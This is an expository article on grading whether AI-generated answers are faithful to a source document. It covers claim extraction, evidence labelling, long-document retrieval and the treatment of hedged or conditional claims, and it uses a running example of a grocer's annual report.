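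The judge prompt in *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools and search documents, counts a claim as grounded if it needs only trivial common-sense reasoning and as "partially grounded" if it needs more. This helps sort claims, but the grader still has to decide whether the partially grounded ones pass.

Causal guesses should normally fail. "Revenue rose because the company opened 12 stores" is plausible, and the annual report states both facts, but revenue may have risen because prices went up or the older stores sold more. These guesses are easy to miss because a few words can introduce them, as in "revenue rose to $540 million, helped by 12 new stores".

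A forecast can pass if the document makes it. Ding and colleagues' judge prompt allows a sentence to be weaker or less certain than the document but not stronger, so an answer can say that the distribution centre "could" reach capacity in 2027 but not that it "will". A forecast that the document doesn't make is an extrapolation and fails unless the question asks for one. Whether a hedge such as "may" should make the grade more lenient is a separate question.

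### A rule for graders

Before grading, the grader records the reference source, what the model could see of it, and which source prevails if sources conflict. If the user supplied a document and asked about it without mentioning outside knowledge, the grader assumes the user wanted an answer based only on the document. The grader then applies the following rule to each claim.

1. **Restatement.** Accept it if it is no more certain and no wider in scope than the document. Reject strengthening and contradictions.
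2. **Arithmetic.** Accept it if the document gives every figure and the calculation needs no further assumption.
3. **Combined passages.** Accept the combination if the document establishes the connection between them.
4. **Common knowledge.** Accept it if the document's usual readers would need it only to understand what the document says. If it adds a new fact, treat it as an outside fact.
5. **Outside facts.** Reject them, even if they are true, and record them under their own label. If the task allows them, accept those that a reliable source confirms and that the answer identifies as coming from outside the document.
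6. **Causes.** Accept a causal claim only if the document makes the connection or if it meets the conditions for a permitted outside fact.
7. **Statements of absence.** Accept "the document doesn't say" only if the information really is missing.
8. **Forecasts, when the question doesn't ask for one.** Accept the document's own forecasts, with no more certainty than the document gives them. Reject any others, unless the task allows outside facts and a reliable source has published the forecast.
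9. **Forecasts, when the question asks for one.** The answer should first give whatever the document says about the future, or say that it says nothing. Accept a further forecast if it is a marked inference and every fact it rests on passes the rules above. Reject it if the answer attributes it to the document or gives no basis for it. Don't grade it on whether it later comes true. For the grocer, an acceptable answer would be: "The report gives no expansion plans. It does say that the distribution centre may reach capacity in 2027, so my guess is that the company will look for more warehouse space."

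## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each against a long document

The rules above apply to one claim at a time, so a grader first has to turn the answer into claims. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Add the context that each claim needs to make sense on its own.
3. Find the passages in the document that bear on the claim.
4. Compare the claim with those passages.
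5. Label the claim, for example as supported or unsupported.
6. Record the passage that justifies the label.

A person can do this by hand, and automated graders follow similar steps using one or more language models. The first two steps need care even though the comparison looks harder, because a claim that gets lost or reworded there is never checked fairly against the document.

### Splitting a sentence without changing it

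The grocer's first sentence gives a number of stores, a state and a year, so a grader could check it as one claim or three. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, but it could be split further, into claims such as "California exists". They also cite earlier findings that smaller claims don't consistently make checking more accurate. A grader can reasonably stop splitting when the parts could no longer get different verdicts.

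Splitting can also create claims that nobody made. A worked example in the prompts for *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, divides "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts, one of which is "the doors are paint". CLATTER counts a claim as unsupported if the document contradicts or doesn't confirm any one of its parts, so a single bad split can cause a sentence that the document supports to be marked unsupported.

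The fourth sentence of the grocer's answer, "If demand holds, the company may expand into Indiana", is especially easy to damage.

| What the splitter produces | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "If demand holds, the company may expand into Indiana" | Unsupported |
| "Demand holds" and "The company may expand into Indiana" | The first could pass if the report describes steady demand; the second is unsupported |
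| "The company will expand into Indiana" | Unsupported, or wrongly "contradicted" because the report lists no plans |
| Nothing, because the splitter skips speculation | No verdict, so the sentence escapes |

The second split gives the answer credit for a statement it never made. The third would do more harm if the report did contain the sentence about Indiana, including its condition. The original claim would then pass, but "will expand" would fail because it is stronger than the report's claim, and the grader would blame the model for a change the splitter introduced.

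Some tools make this mistake more likely. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a grammatical parser to find claims that need further splitting. The parser flags any claim with an adverbial clause, such as an "if" clause, and a repair step then cuts the claim at the clause boundary. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) is safer. It tells the model to list the relationships in the sentence, including conditions, negations and who said what, and then to write claims that mean the same on their own as they did in context.

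*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps a core claim together with its qualifiers, such as a date or a restriction, and marks each part right or wrong. A claim about France's population can then earn credit for the figure even if the year is wrong. Partial credit is less suitable for conditions and hedges. "The distribution centre will reach capacity in 2027" gets the building and the year right but overstates the certainty, and a supplier could lose money by relying on it. The grader should fail the whole claim and note which part was wrong.

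### Sentences that never get checked

Metropolitansky and Larson's own tool, Claimify, can drop claims from an answer before they are checked. It uses a language model to select the sentences with verifiable content, resolve ambiguities and then write out the claims. The selection step discards "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan" because "could" makes it speculative. In another example, it keeps a statement that human activities threaten some organisms but cuts the remark that those organisms "may not survive much longer". It also discards statements about a lack of information. Claimify would therefore probably drop two sentences from the grocer's answer, the one about Indiana and the one saying that the report sets out no plans.

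That makes sense for Claimify, which was built to find statements that a fact-checker can test against evidence about the world. Whether a company "may" expand is hard to test that way. But a grader of document-based answers only has to check whether the document says so, which is easier. Anyone who uses an extraction tool for this job should remove its exclusions for speculation and missing information, or hedged speculation will pass unchecked.

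Ambiguous sentences can also go unchecked. One of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which leaves unclear whether each company did both. Claimify keeps such a sentence only if readers who saw the question and context would probably agree on its meaning. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators failed sentences they couldn't interpret. That policy is better for grading, because a dropped sentence in effect passes.

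Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. DnD captured 92% of the verifiable information, but 11% of its claims did not follow from the text they came from. VeriScore had almost no such errors but captured only 56% of the information. Claimify captured 88%, and 99% of its claims followed from the text. GPT-4o did both the extraction and most of the scoring, although the researchers checked samples by hand. The figures also exclude speculation by definition, so they don't show how well any method would handle the sentence about Indiana. A simple safeguard is to confirm that every sentence of the answer has produced at least one claim or a recorded reason for having none.

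### Restoring context

A grader can't check "Its revenue rose by $40 million" without context. The grader needs something like "[The grocer's] revenue rose by $40 million [from 2024 to 2025]". Claimify puts the words it has inferred in brackets like these so that a reviewer can see them.

Missing context can reverse the verdict on a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith argued for government regulations. A splitter might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations", and a fact-checker might then reject the claim after finding that he opposes regulating healthcare. The researchers checked claims with and without the missing context, and adding it changed the verdict on 11% to 14% of claims for each splitting method. The evidence came from web searches, which return different pages when the wording changes,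 so the effect is probably smaller when the document is fixed.

Restoring context can also add too much to a claim. One answer in their data described digital health technologies that could make healthcare more affordable. The extracted claim credited single-cell analysis, brain mapping, smart pills and five other fields with the same effect, and an automated check missed the error. The added words should come only from the question and the rest of the answer. If the grader fills in a claim from the source document, it may correct the error it is supposed to find.

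The judge prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which covers answers based on clinical guidelines, lets the judge use the user's question to work out which patient a claim is about, but never as evidence. Likewise, the question "Why is the grocer expanding into Indiana?" is not evidence that the grocer is expanding there.

### Comparing, labelling and recording

One of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tested for FACTS Grounding has the judge give each sentence one of four labels:

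- **Supported:** the document entails the sentence. The judge must quote an excerpt that fully entails it, and may join several excerpts.
- **Unsupported:** the document does not entail the sentence.
- **Contradictory:** the document shows that the sentence is false. The judge must quote the passage that does so.
- **No attribution required:** the sentence is something like a greeting, a question, an opinion or a disclaimer.

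In the prompt's example, the document contains only the statements that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no attribution. Whether a judge accepts speculation as an "opinion" depends on how it treats hedges, which the next section covers.

The judge has to choose "unsupported" unless it finds indisputable evidence for another verdict, and it may use world knowledge only if that knowledge is "truly trivial". The prompt doesn't define "truly trivial". It seems reasonable to include the fact that 2025 comes after 2024 and to exclude Ohio's population, which most people would have to look up. The fact that the Masters winner gets a green jacket is a borderline case, so a team of graders needs a few agreed examples.

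For mixed cases, *Verifiable by Construction* also counts a whole claim as contradicted if the quoted passage contradicts any point in it. If the passage neither contradicts the claim nor fully supports it, the judge decides whether the claim overstates something in the passage or adds something that isn't in the passage. The sentence about the distribution centre is an overstatement, which restoring "may" would fix, while the sentence about Indiana is an addition, which can only be fixed by deleting it.

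The last step, recording the passage, makes it possible to audit the verdict. A program can also enforce this step. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" stands only if the judge has identified at least one passage backing that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. A "supported" verdict also requires the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. Any verdict that fails these checks becomes "not enough information".

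For the grocer's answer, the finished record might look like this:

| Claim | Passage recorded | Label |
|---|---|---|
| [The grocer] opened 12 stores in Ohio in 2025 | 12 stores opened in 2025, all in Ohio | Supported |
| [The grocer's] revenue rose by $40 million [from 2024 to 2025] | Revenue of $500 million, then $540 million | Supported |
| [The grocer's] distribution centre will reach capacity in 2027 | "may reach capacity in 2027" | Unsupported: overstated |
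| If demand holds, [the grocer] may expand into Indiana | None found | Unsupported: added |
| Ohio has more than 11 million residents | None found | Unsupported: outside fact |
| The report sets out no plans for new stores after 2025 | None found in a search of the whole report | Supported |

### Why "not mentioned" is different from "contradicted"

A claim with either label fails under "use only the report", but the labels are worth separating because an unmentioned claim may still be true and might become acceptable if the user later allows outside facts.

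Confusing unsupported claims with refuted ones can also badly distort the results. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked samples against Wikipedia and other vetted websites. For GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and could not settle 30.5%. A judge that counted the unsettled claims as refuted would have reported that almost a third of the claims were false.

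Their verification prompt guards against this with three worked examples and a rule, in capitals, that a claim is "refuted" only if the evidence states something incompatible with it. If a claim dates a school's founding to 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the claim is refuted. If the evidence only places the school in Paris and describes its art programmes, the verdict is "insufficient". As a backup, a program looks for phrases such as "does not mention" in the judge's explanation of a "refuted" verdict and changes the verdict to "insufficient". The program changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

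The boundary remained difficult. In the Wikipedia sample, a human annotator agreed with 82% of the "refuted" verdicts, 88% of the "supported" ones and 94% of the "insufficient" ones. There were only 33 verdicts of each kind, so the gaps are uncertain, but Saeed and Razniewski expected "refuted" to be the hardest for the same reason.

Fact-checkers can sometimes reasonably treat missing evidence as refutation. The guidelines for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims with web evidence, allow this when the evidence would almost certainly exist if the claim were true. For example, if a government body regularly publishes announcements and none mentions an internet shutdown, annotators may mark a claim that one happened as refuted. But a faithfulness grader judges whether the document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The report doesn't mention Indiana, so "the company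 may expand into Indiana" is unsupported. "The report announces an expansion into Indiana" is contradicted, because that claim is about the report itself.

### Spans, sentences, claims or whole answers

A grader can also label pieces larger or smaller than a claim. Jacovi and colleagues compared several options on 402 answers that people had labelled, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. The ranges below cover the three judges. A "span" is a stretch of the answer that the judge checks separately.

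| What the judge labels | Unfaithful answers passed | Faithful answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer at once | 73–95% | 1–7% |
| Each sentence, then an overall verdict | 45–87% | 1–11% |
| Each sentence, with the four labels, a reason and excerpts | 32–56% | 5–35% |
| One span at a time | 21–79% | 10–22% |

Judging the whole answer at once missed most of the unfaithful ones. Checking smaller pieces caught more of them but also caused more false alarms, partly because each extra piece is another chance to reject a faithful answer by mistake. The prompts also differed in strictness, so piece size can't explain all of the variation. Only about 13% of the answers were unfaithful, and all three judges are now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

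In one variant, the judge rechecked each sentence against only the quoted excerpt. This lowered the share of unfaithful answers that GPT-4o passed from 32% to 18%, but raised the share of faithful answers it rejected from 17% to 39%. An excerpt may be too short to show what it means in the document.

They didn't test claims, which are often smaller than sentences. Labeling each claim is most useful when a sentence mixes supported and unsupported material, such as "revenue rose to $540 million, helped by 12 new stores". The judge can then pass the revenue figure and fail the cause, instead of failing the whole sentence. For most purposes, it is best to label each claim, show the judge the full sentence, and mark the words at fault, here "helped by". The verdict on the whole answer can then be based on the claim labels.

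### What changes when the document is long

A judge can read all of a four-page document before each verdict. For a 200-page annual report, many systems first search for relevant passages and show the judge only those. If the search misses the right passage, the judge will reject a faithful claim, and the rejection will look like an error by the model that wrote the answer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, trained a search model on 12,000 pairs of financial passages and questions. Training raised how often the right passage appeared among its top five results from 67% to 84%.

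The risk grows when a claim depends on several passages. To confirm the $40 million increase, the judge needs the revenue for both years. If the search returns only the passage with the $540 million figure, a careful judge has to reject a correct claim.

A less careful judge may fill gaps in the evidence from memory. *INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on claims that needed several pieces of evidence, with some of the pieces removed. On a set of science facts, GPT-4o correctly rejected only 34% of the claims with incomplete evidence, while two smaller classifiers trained specifically on entailment rejected 79% and 84%. Some of the missing pieces were as obvious as "a hemisphere of earth is a kind of place", so accepting a claim without them was sometimes reasonable. On questions that required linking several facts from Wikipedia, GPT-4o rejected 84% of the claims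 with incomplete evidence. The classifiers were too strict on claims drawn from Wikipedia articles, rejecting about half of those with complete evidence.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a harsher test that gave judges only evidence written for other claims. The smaller of two judges still reached a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and the larger on 21. Most of those verdicts were correct, which makes the problem harder to spot. For example, a judge may get a famous company's revenue right without having found it in the report.

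A grader shouldn't settle on "unsupported" after one search. It can search again with different words, read the paragraphs around each result, and look for each part of the claim separately. It also helps to record whether the search found nothing or found a passage that didn't fully support the claim, because only the first suggests that the search may have failed.

A long document may also contradict itself, for instance when it revises an earlier figure. The judge prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) has a "mixed" label for evidence that both supports and refutes part of a claim. Without such a label, the verdict may depend on which page the search returns.

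### Confirming that something is missing

Some claims state that something is absent from the document, such as "The report sets out no plans for new stores after 2025". Checking one means searching the whole report for a passage that disproves it, rather than finding one that supports it. A judge that must quote a supporting excerpt will tend to reject the claim, and one that follows the LLMpedia rule will probably call the evidence "insufficient". These rules work well for ordinary claims, but statements of absence need a separate procedure.

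The simplest way to check the sentence is to search the whole report for plans for new stores, including under words such as "openings", "leases" and "capital spending". If a passage contains such plans, it contradicts the sentence. If a full search finds none, the sentence is supported, and the grader should record what they searched.

A model can do this by reading the report in consecutive chunks and answering the same question about each. But if the model wrongly reports a plan in 1% of chunks, and these errors are independent, a report of 100 chunks has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A person should therefore read every passage the model flags before rejecting the sentence.

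A partial search can also mislead the judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if cited documents were still in force, given a record of which documents had been replaced. When some replacements were missing from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did with no record at all, even when the entry stated, truthfully, only that no replacement was recorded. When the record was marked as unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges recovered most of the performance they had shown without it, but their false alarms also returned. By the same logic, a judge given five passages from an annual report should be told that they are only part of the report.

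### A complete system for financial documents

FinGround combines all these steps for company filings. It searches text and tables, splits an answer into claims, and sorts them into six types, including numerical, comparative and computational. It then matches each claim to evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a computational claim like the grocer's $40 million increase, it works out the formula, retrieves the inputs and redoes the calculation, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding.

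If FinGround finds no evidence for a claim, it labels the claim unverifiable and searches again. It then rewrites contradicted and unverifiable claims, citing the paragraph or table cell. When three or more claims in an answer need rewriting, it regenerates the whole answer. Guo and colleagues also offer a mode that removes failed claims instead of repairing them. That mode would suit the sentence about Indiana, since no passage in the report could support a rewritten version.

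Across three sets of financial questions, an average of 4.1% of the claims in FinGround's answers were contradicted or unverifiable, 78% fewer than when GPT-4o answered with step-by-step reasoning. Part of that improvement came from better search. When both systems used FinGround's search on one of the sets, the rates were 3.6% for FinGround and 11.3% for GPT-4o, a reduction of 68%. This is good evidence that checking claims helps beyond finding better passages. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and a current one might make fewer errors for claim checking to remove.

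The detector, a small model trained on GPT-4o's labels, caught 90.2% of the hallucinated claims in a separate test, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. It was much weaker when a false figure was within 5% of the true one, catching only 71% in a sample of 50.

Of 300 claims that FinGround rewrote, 93.2% were faithful but 4.1% contained a new error, so rewritten claims need checking too. In one case, an answer had reported that a company's operating margin improved by 3.2 percentage points. FinGround changed this to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1.

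In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts asked the system 1,847 questions and reported 27 hallucinations that it had missed. About 15 of these were calculations whose inputs were not in the retrieved passages. In their error analysis, Guo and colleagues found that 52% of the false alarms involved hedged language, such as risk disclosures containing "may" or "could potentially".

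## Judging hedged and conditional claims

Hedged wording is hard to grade because the grader must first decide what a word like "may" commits the answer to. Such wording figured in about half of FinGround's false alarms. The grocer's annual report neither mentions expanding into Indiana nor rules it out, so on one reading "The company may expand into Indiana" is true.

### What "may" means when the document is silent

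The linguist Angelika Kratzer gave the standard account of words like "may" and "must" in *What "Must" and "Can" Must and Can Mean* (1977). Their meaning depends on some body of information, which a speaker can name with a phrase like "in view of the report". Roughly, something may be the case in view of the report if it is compatible with the information in the report.

If a grader applies only this account, every hedged guess counts as supported when the document doesn't address the subject. The annual report is compatible with an expansion into Indiana, but also with an expansion into Michigan, the closure of half the stores and a sale to a rival. A shorter report would support more of these guesses, and a blank page nearly all of them, because there would be less text to contradict them.

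A hedged claim can still fail on this reading if the document rules it out. In *Possibility* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking imagines a salvage crew looking for a sunken ship. The mate makes mistakes working from an old log and says the wreck may be in a certain bay. A more careful look at the log shows that the ship went down at least thirty miles away. Hacking concludes that it was never possible for the wreck to be in the bay, although nobody knew better at the time. For a grader, this means the whole document counts, including the parts the model overlooked. If page 90 of the annual report committed the company to staying within Ohio until 2030, that would contradict "may expand into Indiana next year".

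But most hedged guesses concern things that the document neither supports nor excludes. What readers infer from a sentence beyond its literal meaning helps explain what is wrong with these guesses. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners draw such inferences by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful. In one of his examples, a driver who has run out of petrol is told that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open, since the remark would otherwise be useless. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. One of the rules he thought speakers normally follow is "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

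Suppose someone asks a model what comes next for the grocer, using only the report, and the model answers that the company may expand into Indiana. A helpful speaker would not pick one of the 49 states besides Ohio without a reason, so the reader will assume that the report contains one. The answer therefore falsely implies that something in the report suggests an expansion into Indiana.

A grader should check what a sentence implies as well as what it states, because support depends on what a reader would accept. Someone who heard "According to the report, the company may expand into Indiana" and then read the report would feel misled, even if the misleading part was only implied.

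Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. "The company may expand into Indiana, though nothing in the report points that way" is odd but consistent, and it no longer misleads anyone about the report, so an openly marked guess needs different treatment from a bare "may".

There is some evidence that readers take hedges to mean more than "not ruled out". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia et al., 2025) matches hedges to probabilities using a meta-analysis of how people interpret them, and puts "possible" at roughly 40% to 55% and "likely" at 55% to 70%. If people took "possible" to mean only "not ruled out", it would fit a 1% chance just as well. These figures are only a guide, because the paper's list of hedges doesn't include "may" and people may read a hedge differently inside a real answer.

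A hedged claim needs less evidence than a firm one, but it still needs some. If a company's annual report mentioned a lease on a shop in Indianapolis, a reader would accept that the company may expand into Indiana, though not that it will. A grader can quickly check for such evidence by swapping the detail for another of the same kind. If the report supports "may expand into Michigan" just as well, then it doesn't support either claim.

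### Five kinds of hedged sentence

The verdicts below assume that the user said to use only the report.

| Kind | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copied hedge | The distribution centre may reach capacity in 2027. | Accept |
| Added possibility | The company may expand into Indiana. | Reject |
| Added conditional | If demand holds, the company may expand into Indiana. | Reject |
| Guess attributed to the document | The report suggests that the company may expand into Indiana. | Reject as contradicted |
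| Marked inference | The report doesn't mention Indiana. All 12 new stores were in Ohio, so my guess is that a neighbouring state comes next. | Reject, but accept if the user asked for a forecast |

#### A hedge copied from the document

An answer that keeps the company's "may" also has to apply it to the same claim as the report does. "The distribution centre will reach capacity, possibly in 2027" hedges only the date, but the report never says that the centre is certain to fill up.

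Replacing one hedge with another can also change the claim. "Could" and "might" are safe substitutes for "may". "Is likely to" fails because it is stronger, going by the probabilities above. "Is unlikely to" also fails, because it changes the report's prediction.

Sometimes an answer hedges something the document states firmly, as in "Revenue may have risen by $40 million." Ding and colleagues' prompt would allow this, since the answer is less certain than the document. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, check whether a model's list of claims matches its earlier reasoning, using a stricter prompt that treats hedging a certainty as a change of meaning. For document-based answers, it seems better to accept the claim and note the needless hedge, because the answer understates the document but adds nothing unsupported.

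#### An added possibility

"The company may expand into Indiana" fails because nothing in the report suggests it will expand there. Adding more hedges, as in "could potentially", doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

Hedged causal claims are harder to judge. "The new stores may have contributed to the rise in revenue" has more support than the Indiana sentence because it rests on two facts in the report. But the report doesn't connect them, and a reader would probably take the sentence as the company's own explanation. It should fail under the rule that the causal connection must come from the document. The answer could instead give both facts and state that the report doesn't explain the increase.

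#### An added conditional

A conditional is a claim that two things are connected, and the report doesn't connect demand with expansion. The conditional can look safer than a plain prediction because it leaves open whether demand will hold and whether the company will expand. "If demand holds" also assumes that demand is currently strong. The revenue figures may suggest this, but they could equally reflect higher prices.

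Some added conditionals are fine. "If revenue rises by another $40 million in 2026, it will reach $580 million" doesn't appear in the report either, but it follows from the 2025 figure by addition. The grader should assume the condition is true and ask whether the document then supports the rest of the sentence. The report gives no reason to expect stores in Indiana even if demand holds.

#### A guess attributed to the document

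"The report suggests that the company may expand into Indiana" is a claim about the report, and it is false. It is worse than the bare guess because it explicitly attributes the idea to the report. A reader who trusts the answer might repeat it as the company's own position.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) calls this fault "unsupported inference" and includes it among ten errors that a judge model checks for in summaries of financial texts. The paper gives "this suggests" and "indicating strong performance" as typical wording. Such phrases aren't always wrong. For example, "The report suggests that the distribution centre has limited spare room" is a fair reading of a warning that the centre may be full in 2027. The grader should look for a passage that supports the inference, and reject the claim if there isn't one.

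#### A marked inference

The marked inference in the table separates what the report contains from what the model concluded, so the reader can judge the step between them. Here the reader can see that the inference is weak, because 12 stores in Ohio are at least as good a sign that the company wants to stay there. A bare "may" would have hidden that weakness.

A phrase like "I think" isn't enough to support a guess. "I think the company may expand into Indiana" identifies the guess as the model's but gives no basis for it. The passages cited for a marked inference also have to be real and relevant to the conclusion, since citing an unrelated passage makes a guess seem better supported than it is.

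When the user's instruction is "use only the report", even a good inference that is marked as one is an addition the user didn't ask for. It makes sense to reject it under a separate label, because it doesn't mislead the reader about the report as the other rejected sentences do.

### Three rules that graders use

Existing evaluations treat hedged claims in three quite different ways, and the Indiana sentence gets a different result under each.

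#### A hedge does not cancel a claim

Mohammadi instructs his judge to count a claim even when the answer hedges it. An answer may signal a gap in any way, including silence, "I don't know" or a suggestion to ask someone else. Advice about a next step counts as a claim only if it states or implies a fact. "Check the company's website for its plans" would pass, but "Check the company's website for its Indiana plans" would not, because it implies that the company has plans for Indiana.

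Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had people mark unsupported statements in answers about images. The instructions told annotators to leave uncertain phrases such as "it looks like" unmarked, but to judge whether the image supports the claim itself. The word "might" therefore doesn't excuse "It might be a Mexican restaurant" if nothing in the picture suggests Mexican food. The paper also describes expressions of uncertainty as desirable and not to be marked, which could be misread as exempting the whole hedged claim.

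Removing the hedge from a claim before checking it works reasonably well for images, which don't contain hedges unless they show text. With documents, it causes the same error as a splitter that turns "may" into "will". The hedge has to stay in the claim during the comparison, though a hedged claim still needs support.

#### Speculation is exempt

Other graders exempt speculation from the check, sometimes unintentionally. One FACTS Grounding prompt has a "no attribution required" label that covers opinions as well as greetings. A judge could reasonably read "The company may expand into Indiana" as the model's opinion. The sentence would then need no support, and the answer could pass. A grader who uses such a label should add that predictions about the document's subject count as claims, not opinions.

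Prompts for judging whether a claim is verifiable can have the same effect. Liu and Wang reproduce one from FactBench, a benchmark for factual accuracy. Under this prompt, a judge decides, without consulting evidence, whether a claim is specific and objective enough to check. Speculation about the future counts as verifiable only if the claim states a condition, such as the claim that gold could become more viable in consumer electronics if its price fell. According to the prompt, a stated condition lets a judge assess whether the claim is logical and plausible.

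Applied to the grocer, the prompt would probably give these results:

- "The company may expand into Indiana" is not verifiable, so a grader who checks only verifiable claims never looks at it.
- "If demand holds, the company may expand into Indiana" is verifiable, and it sounds plausible.

Adding three words moves the sentence into the other category, although the report supports neither version. The second result is also risky because plausibility is the wrong test. Most hedged speculation is plausible, which is why models produce it and readers believe it.

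The prompt makes more sense in Liu and Wang's own work, which trains models to attach a confidence score to each claim they make from memory. Their training penalizes responses that score too low on verifiability, which discourages vague speculation.

When a report gives no plans for expansion, a model can say so, which is both honest and supported. This option weakens the best argument for exempting speculation, which is that developers want models to admit uncertainty, and punishing hedged claims might teach them to sound certain. That risk would be serious if a model could only choose between "may expand" and "will expand".

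#### A hedge should match the model's confidence

The third approach gives credit for hedges that are honest about the model's own uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure this by comparing two numbers for each assertion in an answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the assertion, judging only by how the answer puts it. Confidence comes from asking the model the same question again, 20 times in their tests, and taking the share of new answers that don't contradict the assertion. The score for an answer is then:

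faithfulness = 1 − the average gap between decisiveness and confidence

Suppose a model states a date flatly, for a decisiveness of 1.0, but 8 of the 20 new answers contradict it. Its confidence is then 0.6, the gap between the two is 0.4, and the score is 0.6. If it had written "probably" and a reader took that to mean 60%, the score would be 1. The score also falls when the model hedges a claim that none of its new answers contradict.

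The Gemini and GPT models tested in 2024 did badly. On a version of the score that gives equal weight to every level of confidence, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The tested models scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt and at most 0.70 when told to express uncertainty. Training can help more than prompting. Eikema and colleagues trained three small open models on answers whose hedges matched the models' own consistency. With the better of two methods, the models' scores rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79.

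Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, redefine hallucinations as confident errors and treat a suitably hedged error as "a hypothesis offered for consideration". They argue that a model can't reliably tell its correct answers from its mistakes, so withholding every doubtful answer would discard many correct ones. In a simulation with a typical confidence signal, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding answers meant losing 52% of the correct ones. Honest hedging would keep those correct answers and warn the reader about possible errors.

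This is a strong argument for the case they discuss, which is factual questions answered from memory. They explicitly set aside answers that contradict a source text. "Faithful" in their work means true to the model's internal state, not to a document. The two can come apart in either direction:

| Sentence | If the model is asked again | Match with the model's confidence | Support in the report |
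|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio has more than 11 million residents. | It always agrees | Good | None |
| The company may expand into Indiana. | About half the new answers contradict it | Good | None |
| The distribution centre may reach capacity in 2027. | It never contradicts this | Poor | Full |

The last row looks strange because the model loses marks for copying the report correctly. The sentence expresses the company's uncertainty, while the model is certain about what the report contains. The score doesn't distinguish the company's uncertainty from the model's.

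Consistency across repeated answers is also a poor guide to whether a document supports them. Pawar and colleagues had models summarise invented financial texts that were designed to cause mistakes, and sampled ten summaries of each. An automated comparison found that all ten summaries had essentially the same meaning for 99% of the texts that led to hallucinations. The comparison may be too coarse to separate "may acquire" from "will acquire", so the true figure could be lower. Still, a model that makes the same mistake every time will look confident, so a measure based on its confidence won't catch the mistake.

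The model's own uncertainty belongs in a document-based answer when it concerns how to read the document. For example, "The report gives revenue of $540 million but doesn't make clear whether this includes online sales" is useful if the report is unclear on that point, which the grader can check by reading the passage.

Mohammadi's approach is the best of the three for document-based answers, with the hedge kept in the claim while the grader checks it. Graders can separately measure whether a model is honest about its uncertainty. However, a hedged guess and a confident invention both fail, so a pass-or-fail grade gives the model no credit for caution. Labeling the two differently preserves the distinction for scoring.

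### When the answer drops the document's hedge

The reverse fault is to drop a hedge that the document contains, which makes the claim stronger than it was in the document. Models in Mohammadi's tests still strengthened claims after he told them to stay within the text.

Pawar and colleagues list "omission of qualifiers" as a separate category. To elicit such omissions, they asked a model to write financial texts full of phrases like "preliminary estimates suggest" and "subject to regulatory approval", with at least four or five important claims heavily qualified. These phrases show that a document can hedge without using "may". A summary that reports a merger but leaves out "subject to regulatory approval" presents a plan as a settled fact, even if every other word is accurate.

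The best-known measurements come from summaries of science. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the source's, such as a general statement about a treatment based on a result about the people in a study. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

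Those figures mostly concern scope, so they don't show how often a model turns "may" into "will". The models are also old. But the figures suggest that a general instruction to be accurate isn't enough, and that a grader should check specifically for lost qualifiers.

Grading works best when the grader starts from the passage in the document, marks every word that limits the claim, and looks for each one in the answer. In "may reach capacity in 2027", those words are "may" and "2027". A longer passage might also limit the claim to one region, one group of customers or one set of assumptions.

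### How hedges sway judge models

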